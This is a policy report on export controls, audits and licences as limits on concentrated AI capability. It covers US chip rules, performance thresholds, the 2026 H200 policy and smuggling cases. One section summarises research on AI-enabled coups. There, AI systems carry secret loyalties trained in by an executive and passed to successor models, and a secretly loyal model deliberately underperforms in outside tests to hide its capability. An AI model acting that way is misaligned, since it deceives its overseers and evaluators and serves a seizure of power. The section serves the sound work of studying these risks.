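# Export controls, audits and licensing as partial limits on the concentration of advanced AI capability

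## What concentration of AI capability means and where the tools act on it

Concentration of AI capability means that one state, a few companies or a few people hold a large share of the world's most advanced AI. This means frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which in 2026 include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Governments and researchers have three main hard tools for limiting who accumulates this capability. Export controls restrict the transfer of chips, and more recently of models, to foreign buyers and users. Audits let outsiders check what a developer has built and how the developer uses it. Licences would require developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Export controls have the longest record. The United States has tightened them on advanced chips bound for China since October 2022.

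It matters a good deal who does the holding, because a measure that breaks up one holding can build up another.

### A state, a few companies, a few people

Concentration in one state became visible in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from this in *Sovereign by necessity* that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days.

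Concentration in a few companies is clearest in hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Concentration of AI capability in a few people happens inside a company or government, where outsiders can hardly see it. Developers run their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees use versions with few safety guardrails. A chief executive who demanded sole, unmonitored use of such a model, perhaps citing security or productivity, would have a capability that the company's own staff lacked. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes this hypothetical example as a likely development.

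The holdings of countries, companies and individuals overlap. All five of the big hardware owners are American, so their share is also part of the American share, and a chief executive runs each of them. If a government merged its country's developers into a single secure project to keep their models from a rival state, a few officials would replace a few companies as the dominant group.

### How capability is made and how it spreads

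*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data, algorithms and people as the four inputs a frontier model needs. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Data is the material a model learns from. Algorithms determine the model's structure and how it learns. People are the skilled staff who combine the other three.

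During training, thousands of chips in a data centre process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Further rounds of training, some using human feedback, make the model more useful. The final weights are just a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, including many copies of it at once.

Policy focuses on chips because they are the one input that a government can easily withhold. Data, algorithms and finished weights are information, which can be copied without removing the original. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop and inspectors can count, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The supply chain is also very narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and chips designed by Nvidia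 account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share at 83 per cent, but that figure measures the value of chips sold in the first quarter of 2026 rather than the processing power of the whole stock.

Once a model's weights exist, its capability can spread beyond the developer in several ways. With API access, customers use the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights and can log the use and cut it off. A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the model after that, and users can train its safeguards out. Someone who steals unpublished weights gets the whole model. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, doesn't require a copy of the weights but transfers only part of the capability. Engineers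 who change employers or countries also take their know-how with them.

A lead also erodes with time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. Meanwhile, the cost of building a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. So a state or company short of chips can nearly always build last year's model but has great trouble building this year's. Chip controls therefore delay competitors, and the value of that delay depends on how much a year's lead matters. People who expect AI to speed up AI research think it could matter enormously.

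### Where each tool acts

| Tool | Point on the path | Holding it can limit most directly | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | An input: compute | A rival state's | Smuggled, rented and home-made chips; more efficient training; models built elsewhere |
| Model export controls | Access to weights or to a running model | A rival state's | Weights already published; distillation; other states' models |
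| Audits | Knowledge of what a developer has and does | That of a few people inside a developer | Anything the auditor cannot see; any finding that nobody acts on |
| Developer licences | Permission to train, keep or release a model | A company's, or that of its leaders | Developers outside the licensing state; work that the regulator never hears of |

The word "licence" has two meanings here. An export licence is government permission for a particular transfer of a controlled item. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants export licences. Whether a chip needs one depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. A developer licence would be permission to train, keep or release a frontier model, even within the developer's own country.

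Each tool is a partial limit because it acts at only one stage, while capability can spread at every stage. BIS can refuse a sale to a Chinese buyer, but the buyer may still get the chips through diversion (delivery to a buyer or use that the rules forbid) or use chips in a data centre elsewhere through remote access, without owning or importing them. If another developer publishes a strong model, the buyer can use it instead of training its own. Controls on models apply at that later stage, but they come too late for models already on the open internet.

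An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices, based on information that is not public. It often includes red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model or a safeguard fail. An audit alone changes only what people know. A licensing authority can forbid things, but without audits it would have to rely on the developer's own account of what it was permitting. Both tools apply only within the state that imposes them. Export controls have effects abroad, but they don't limit how a domestic company or its chief executive uses the chips the company already has.

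### Who holds compute and frontier models now

The most common figure for the division of compute among countries is 90 per cent for the United States and China together. Woodward and Rogoyski use it in August 2026, writing that the two countries "control" that share of the computing power behind frontier AI. Their source is the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* has a slightly different claim, that 90 per cent of this computing power "is in" the two countries, and its footnote leads to a data note from June 2025. There Epoch AI estimated that, as of May 2025, the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work.)

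The figure was more than a year old when Woodward and Rogoyski published it. It measures where clusters are located, not who owns or controls them, and an American company can own a data centre abroad while a Chinese company rents space in it. The Chinese part of the figure is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data in its own analysis, treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

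Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer, lower estimate. In October 2026, Epoch used customs records to trace where chips had gone and found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, for a joint share of about 82 per cent. The drop from 90 per cent is not evidence of a trend, because the two estimates count different things by different methods.

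A third measure is ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American owners. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the standard unit), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, against a world total of around 20 million. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to about 8 per cent. By each of these measures, the United States has at least five times as much compute as China.

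Among companies, Google leads with about a quarter of the world total. Stead and Hobbs write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, in which Meta owned roughly 10 per cent and the other four big owners together held about 61 per cent.

Owners and users are different companies, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The developers look much smaller when measured by use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used some 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the total was probably under half even with Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta added. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller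 developers and open-weight models, among others. These estimates are more tentative than Epoch's usual work, but it is fairly clear that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch illustrates the effect, without forecasting it, by supposing that the two began with a 20 per cent share and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total. They would then have about 80 per cent within five years.

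The division is starker for frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. Their source, CNAS, more carefully says "virtually all", based on the public leaderboard LMArena as it stood in July 2026. LMArena ranks models by which answers users prefer, so a high rank does not prove equal strength at other tasks, such as hacking. British and American government testers measured hacking ability that same month. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break through, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski think this gap is narrowing.

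### From concentrated capability to a seizure of power

An actor can hold the best AI models without ruling anyone. According to Stead and Hobbs, extreme concentration of power requires an actor to acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most people, and then entrench the result so that nobody can reverse it. Export controls, audits and licences act almost entirely on the first step.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of how the acquisition might happen. They start from the premise that every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, and anyone raising a private army will attract notice. They argue that AI systems that surpass top human experts could remove that check through three risk factors.

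The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group. The authors do not expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make such systems follow the law. But a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, a crisis leaves little time for scrutiny, and it is very hard to specify in advance what a machine should do when an order seems to conflict with the law.

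A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper published in April 2025, identifies an executive at a leading developer as the most likely culprit. The executive would have obedient AI systems build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until one was deployed in a ministry or a weapons system. The paper judged that nobody could then easily do this to a prominent model unnoticed, but expected that to change once AI systems did most of the development work and few humans were left to watch. The risk depends heavily on whether methods for detecting secret loyalties keep up with methods for inserting them. Auditors may fall behind simply because they have weaker AI, or less access to the training data, than the company they are checking.

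Exclusive access means only a few people can use the strongest capabilities in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, and a developer that automates its own research may pull far ahead of the others. Within a company, rules that keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff may not constrain its leader.

These factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal systems can be used to insert secret loyalties, and a secretly loyal model can deliberately underperform in outside tests so nobody else learns how capable it is.

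Forethought builds this case from scenarios without giving their probability, and it states that the risks depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025. The main dispute is whether anyone will gain a large and lasting lead. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, lists reasons why nobody might: automated research may stall, laggards may catch up, and competition may keep strong models available to consumers. Forethought answers that having several equally matched companies would greatly lower the risk, but that each company's executives, and the officials above them, could still misuse the AI they had.

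The tools address these dangers unevenly. Forethought wants alignment audits, which look for hidden objectives in a model, as a defence against secret loyalties, and suggests that regulation could require approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments. Export controls do little about any of the three factors. They may even worsen exclusive access if the tools favour incumbents, as some critics say. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

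If a model can help design a weapon or break into a power grid, publishing it to prevent exclusive access also gives that help to terrorists and hostile states. Forethought treats this as a trade-off between coup risk, which is highest when a single actor has a dangerous capability, and proliferation risk, which is highest when everybody has it. Denying everyone access is safe only if the restriction also binds the people who run the project, since otherwise one of them could gain exclusive access.

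Forethought prefers a middle course that varies with the capability. Tools for political strategy should go to almost everyone. Hacking tools should go first to those who defend critical systems, with several parties monitoring their use. Military research should stay restricted and be overseen by more than one branch of government. The trade-off is sharpest for a single national AI project. Such a project could guard its weights better than many separate companies could, but it would leave no outside developer advanced enough to check its models for secret loyalties. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

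## How chip export controls work

American chip controls are meant to limit the concentration of AI capability in one rival state, China. Most of the detail in the rules covers which sales need an export licence and which applications are approved.

### From the chip to the licence

An exporter first classifies the item using BIS's list of controlled goods, which gives each a code. Advanced AI chips carry the code 3A090, and servers built around them carry 4A090. A chip's measured performance determines whether it falls under 3A090, regardless of its maker or model name.

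Next, the exporter checks the item's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important group for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is outside the group, but BIS treats it the same way for these chips.

Whether a chip sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's headquarters as well as the delivery address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a licence is needed if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the buyer itself is somewhere else. Otherwise, a Chinese firm could open a subsidiary in a permitted country and buy there. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. A later rule moved it to a different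 part of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing that rule, so exporters reasonably asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS took a year to clear up the confusion, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) traces to the requirement's move.

If the item, destination and buyer together trigger a license requirement, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which seldom happens. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. A government can loosen or tighten the controls a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

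Take a server with eight Nvidia H100s that a dealer in Singapore wants to sell to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. The server falls under 4A090. Malaysia is not in D:5, but the parent's headquarters are, so the dealer needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. (Since November 2026 most sales of such servers to Malaysia have needed a licence anyway.)

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

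Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and many go from Asian factories to Asian customers without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip, and chip designers depend on American design software, so nearly every leading-edge chip meets one of these conditions. BIS applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, before it wrote one for AI chips.

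The rule applies a product test, based on how the chip was made and whether its performance puts it on the list, and a destination test, based on where the chip is headed. BIS originally confined the destination test to certain country groups, then made it worldwide in January 2025. In November 2026, BIS repealed most of the rule that had introduced the worldwide scope but kept the scope itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this a major development. Under the worldwide scope, a listed chip made in Taiwan stays under American jurisdiction wherever it goes, so BIS can regulate a resale from one foreign country to another, though not every sale needs a licence.

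TSMC complies because it needs American equipment, spare parts and customers. A Chinese factory that has already lost access to most of these has much less reason to comply. The rule therefore works well on allied suppliers but poorly on China's own chipmakers.

### Total processing performance

The main test of whether a chip is on the list is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

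A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The computation in a neural network is mostly this step, repeated an enormous number of times. The formula includes a factor of two because engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Longer numbers are more precise and take more work to process, so the formula gives them more weight.

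Manufacturers' data sheets normally count the multiplication and addition in a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so total processing performance (TPP) is the listed trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,824. The chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so the result is the same. When bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The H200 has the same processor and therefore the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory.

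TPP is an incomplete measure because it covers only arithmetic. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor, and the processor often has to wait for them. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore run a finished model at very different speeds, and a chip with low TPP but fast memory may run one very well.

### Chips built to fit under the line

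BIS published its first controls on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it both scored 4,800 or more on a measure almost identical to TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's leading product at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials had plainly set the thresholds to cover it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, an H100 with slowed links, followed. Both chips were legal and had nearly all the processing power of the originals. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained the V3 model that made it famous on 2,048 H800s.

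A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the condition about links. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the present scheme, which requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The scheme also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers to replace a few big ones. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that BIS meant the package to close loopholes in the 2022 rule and expected to update it at least once a year.

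Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the new scheme's lower tier begins. A chip below 2,400 still needs a licence if its performance density is 3.2 or more, and the H20's is about 2.9. Its limited processing power made it weak for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which made it strong for running models. The US government let Nvidia sell it to China until April 2025, then told the company that it needed licences, and reversed course again that summer.

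| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | Legal until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Built to fit under the October 2023 rule |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
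| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

When a market worth billions of dollars is at stake, a chipmaker will build the best product that any published threshold permits, and the regulator learns which feature it failed to measure only once that product is on sale. A vaguer standard would be harder to design around, but exporters could not tell in advance what was legal. For the whole first year, Chinese buyers could legally get chips nearly as good as the forbidden ones, which also matters for judging the controls.

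### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have expanded a policy about China and some other countries into a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's stated purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to those who accepted certain security conditions.

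The rule divided countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which licence applications faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states. Each middle-tier country had a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allowance was equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s, about half as many as one very large data centre held at the time. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count against the allowance, and companies that met security standards could get authorisations to build more.

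Besides denying chips to China, the tiers would have limited how much compute any country outside the alliance could gather. They would also have required American cloud companies that wanted the most generous authorisation to keep at least half their AI compute in the United States, so much of the world's AI capability would have stayed there.

Nvidia, other companies and several allied governments objected to the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It did not issue a general replacement, and the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026. The document that repealed it also extended licensing to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

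### The January 2026 rule

President Trump announced after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit, so this threshold too follows an existing product. The rule limits memory bandwidth separately because TPP does not measure it.

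To qualify, the exporter has to certify a long list of things, of which these matter most:

- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale.
- No American order will suffer a delay, and the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.
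- The chips are not for military or intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A cloud provider using the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

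An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch, and it does not check where the chips end up.

The opening applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone who wants to resell the chips from one foreign country to another. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 applications a year.

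Testing chips in the United States also allows the government to tax them. The day after BIS issued the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the H200 and the MI325X. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but an H200 going from Taiwan to China now has to pass through an American laboratory, and the tariff is charged when it enters the country. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders, describes the result as in effect a 25 per cent export fee. The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving the sales it is supposed to scrutinise.

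### How many chips the cap allows

CNAS estimates that the 50 per cent cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. Egan and Sanders start from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200, by the end of 2025. From the H200's release date, they estimate that about 2 million of these were H200s. They assume that 85 per cent of those, or 1.7 million, went to users in the United States, and the cap allows half that number. The AMD chips raise the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s.

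Both main assumptions rest on indirect evidence rather than sales records. The split between H100s and H200s is inferred from timing, and the 85 per cent comes from the location of large AI computing clusters in early 2025, of which the United States had 74.4 per cent and the rest of the world outside China 11.5 per cent. Nvidia knows the true numbers and has to report them to BIS, but outsiders can't check them. The estimate also assumes that Washington will license only the two chips on which it collects the tariff. If BIS approved every chip that meets the technical limits, including the H100, CNAS thinks the total could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

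The cap is cumulative and applies to each product separately, so China's allowance for a chip grows only when Americans buy more of that chip. Because American buyers have mostly moved on to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, CNAS expects the allowance to stay about the same.

Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so a full allowance would nearly double that total. CNAS estimates that the allowance is more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026.

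Egan and Sanders doubt that the safeguards would work. Chips can easily change hands once they are inside China, and the rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen out and report military users, although Chinese law obliges those companies to assist the military and the security services. Egan and Sanders find the promise about American supply just as weak. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and advanced packaging as Blackwell, and before the rule existed TSMC's chief executive had described capacity as about three times short of demand. It is hard to see how an exporter could honestly certify that H200s for China take nothing from American supply. CNAS openly favours strict controls, so it reads the rule severely, but the supply objection does not depend on assumptions about Chinese behaviour. BIS can refuse any application and says it will routinely check the certifications.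 It can also change the policy at any time, because export rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment requirement.

### What was licensed and shipped in 2026

The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each company to buy up to 100,000 chips. If all ten bought the maximum, the total would be a million chips, somewhat more than CNAS's estimate of the cap.

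Very few of the H200s arrived, mostly because of Chinese restrictions. In January customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Beijing let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China when Stan (2026) reported those deliveries in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

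The forecast proved too low. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If an H200 sold for $25,000 or more, that is fewer than 100,000 chips, about a ninth of the estimated cap. Several large Chinese internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia therefore cannot have booked most of that stock as sales in the quarter. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and chips stored there are, in practice, already outside American control.

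On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The announcement came a day after BIS released its rule on remote access and less than a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, resigned as chief executive.

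### Have the controls held back Chinese compute?

China has much less compute than the United States. It is hard to tell how much of the difference export controls caused, because nobody can observe how much compute China would have if it had been free to buy chips.

The best evidence that chip export controls matter is the scale of smuggling into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled compute equals about two-thirds of the compute Chinese companies openly owned. Buyers would not take on the cost and legal risk of smuggling on that scale if they could get what they needed legally. CNAS also notes that Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as the critical bottleneck to their progress. The controls have been looser than their reputation suggests. H800 and then H20 chips went to China legally for much of the period, so a modest effect so far would not show that stricter rules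 would fail.

Sceptics of the controls' effect also have a good case. American cloud companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and would presumably own most of the world's compute even under free trade. Attributing the whole gap between the two countries' shares to the controls therefore overstates their effect. The events of 2026 were also close to a natural experiment. The American government allowed exports of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out, so Chinese restrictions limited imports of that class of chip more than American ones did that year.

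The gap in models is also smaller than the gap in chips. American developers have at least five times as much compute, but their models are only months ahead. DeepSeek-V3 showed how much careful engineering could get from a small cluster of second-best chips. But comparing models can understate the effect of the chip gap, because compute also determines how many users a company can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run, and testing a single model measures neither. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

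Huang has argued for years that, in the long run, the controls will help Chinese chipmakers catch up by handing them the Chinese market and the income from it. In April 2026 he called conceding that market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). James likewise concludes that the H200 came too late, with domestic chips already taking over. Beijing's response weakens the argument. After Washington agreed to the sales, Beijing rationed imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and it had been pursuing independence in chips since well before 2022. Selling to China may slow that effort somewhat by drawing demand away from domestic producers, but Nvidia can't keep a market that the Chinese government has decided to close. The controls have probably strengthened that decision by showing that the supply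 could stop.

The controls have very likely reduced Chinese developers' compute substantially, but no one has a reliable figure for how much. The reduction should grow if the rules hold. CNAS says American compute has been roughly tripling each year, so any fixed quantity of exports matters less over time. A full allowance of 850,000 H200s would have been a little over 4 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the world total also tripled, it would be about 1.4 per cent a year later. Egan and Sanders worry more about the precedent, and expect chipmakers to ask for the same terms for Blackwell, which would increase Chinese capability far more.

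### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Until now the executive branch has set the limits on AI chips, and it moved the H200 out of the presumption of denial with a single rule. A statutory ban would bind the president as well as BIS. Representative Brian Mast's original House version went further in one respect by letting Congress review and block individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales.

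Supporters attached the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks, its Senate sponsor, got it into the Senate version in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The package also included the Chip Security Act, on tracking where chips go, and the Match Act, on chipmaking machines. Beijing condemned the package as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

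Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in the negotiations on 3 December by agreeing to include all three measures. Huang, by then back as chief executive, testified before the Senate the same day. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes part of the momentum to criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export laws. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the three measures in the House bill and predicts that Congress will pass them within days. They were not yet law as of 9 December.

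## Smuggling, front companies and rented computing power

A ban on Blackwell sales would restrict Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips, but Chinese companies already get much of their advanced compute without buying it openly. An intermediary in a permitted country may order chips and send them on to China. A company registered in Singapore or Malaysia but run from China may buy them in its own name. Or a Chinese company may rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad. Shipping controlled chips to China without a licence was always illegal, but officials left renting largely alone until November 2026. All three routes weaken the limit on China's AI capability, and most of the documented cases run through Southeast Asia.

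### Resale through intermediaries

The largest known prosecution began in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, identifies it as Super Micro.

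According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the accused had a company in Southeast Asia order servers meant for customers in China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents presented it as the user. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but they don't give a total for the whole period.

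The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it too. Prosecutors allege that both times the group set out non-working replicas in a rented warehouse after the real servers had gone to China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the manager from the Taiwan office is a fugitive.

Ordinary checks stopped another alleged scheme. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, placed in the name of a Thai company for about $170 million. 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One of the accused certified that the servers were not going there, and later paid more than $20 million in advance. But the seller noticed that an email thread about the compliance review included somebody from a Chinese company and nobody from the Thai one, and the chipmaker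 could not verify the Thai buyer. The sale fell through, as did an attempt to order another 500 servers in April 2024.

A seller can evidently catch a crude scheme by asking whether the buyer is real. But the Super Micro buyer was a real company with a real warehouse, so the inspectors would have had to confirm that the machines they saw worked and were the ones on the invoice.

### Companies that are foreign only on paper

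The headquarters test, under which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence, works only if the seller knows the buyer's real parent company. The year of confusion over whether the test still applied created another gap. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, cites a single anonymous Reuters source in the chip supply chain who said hundreds of thousands of chips went through this gap. Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the licence requirement by letter, so BIS's clarification in May 2026 changed nothing for the company. The clarification did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already installed.

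The best-documented suspected front company is Megaspeed, a Singapore business that rents out AI computing power. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts its early history from *New York Times* reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department announced the headquarters test, a holding company owned by Megaspeed executive Alice Huang transferred ownership of Megaspeed to a newly registered Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

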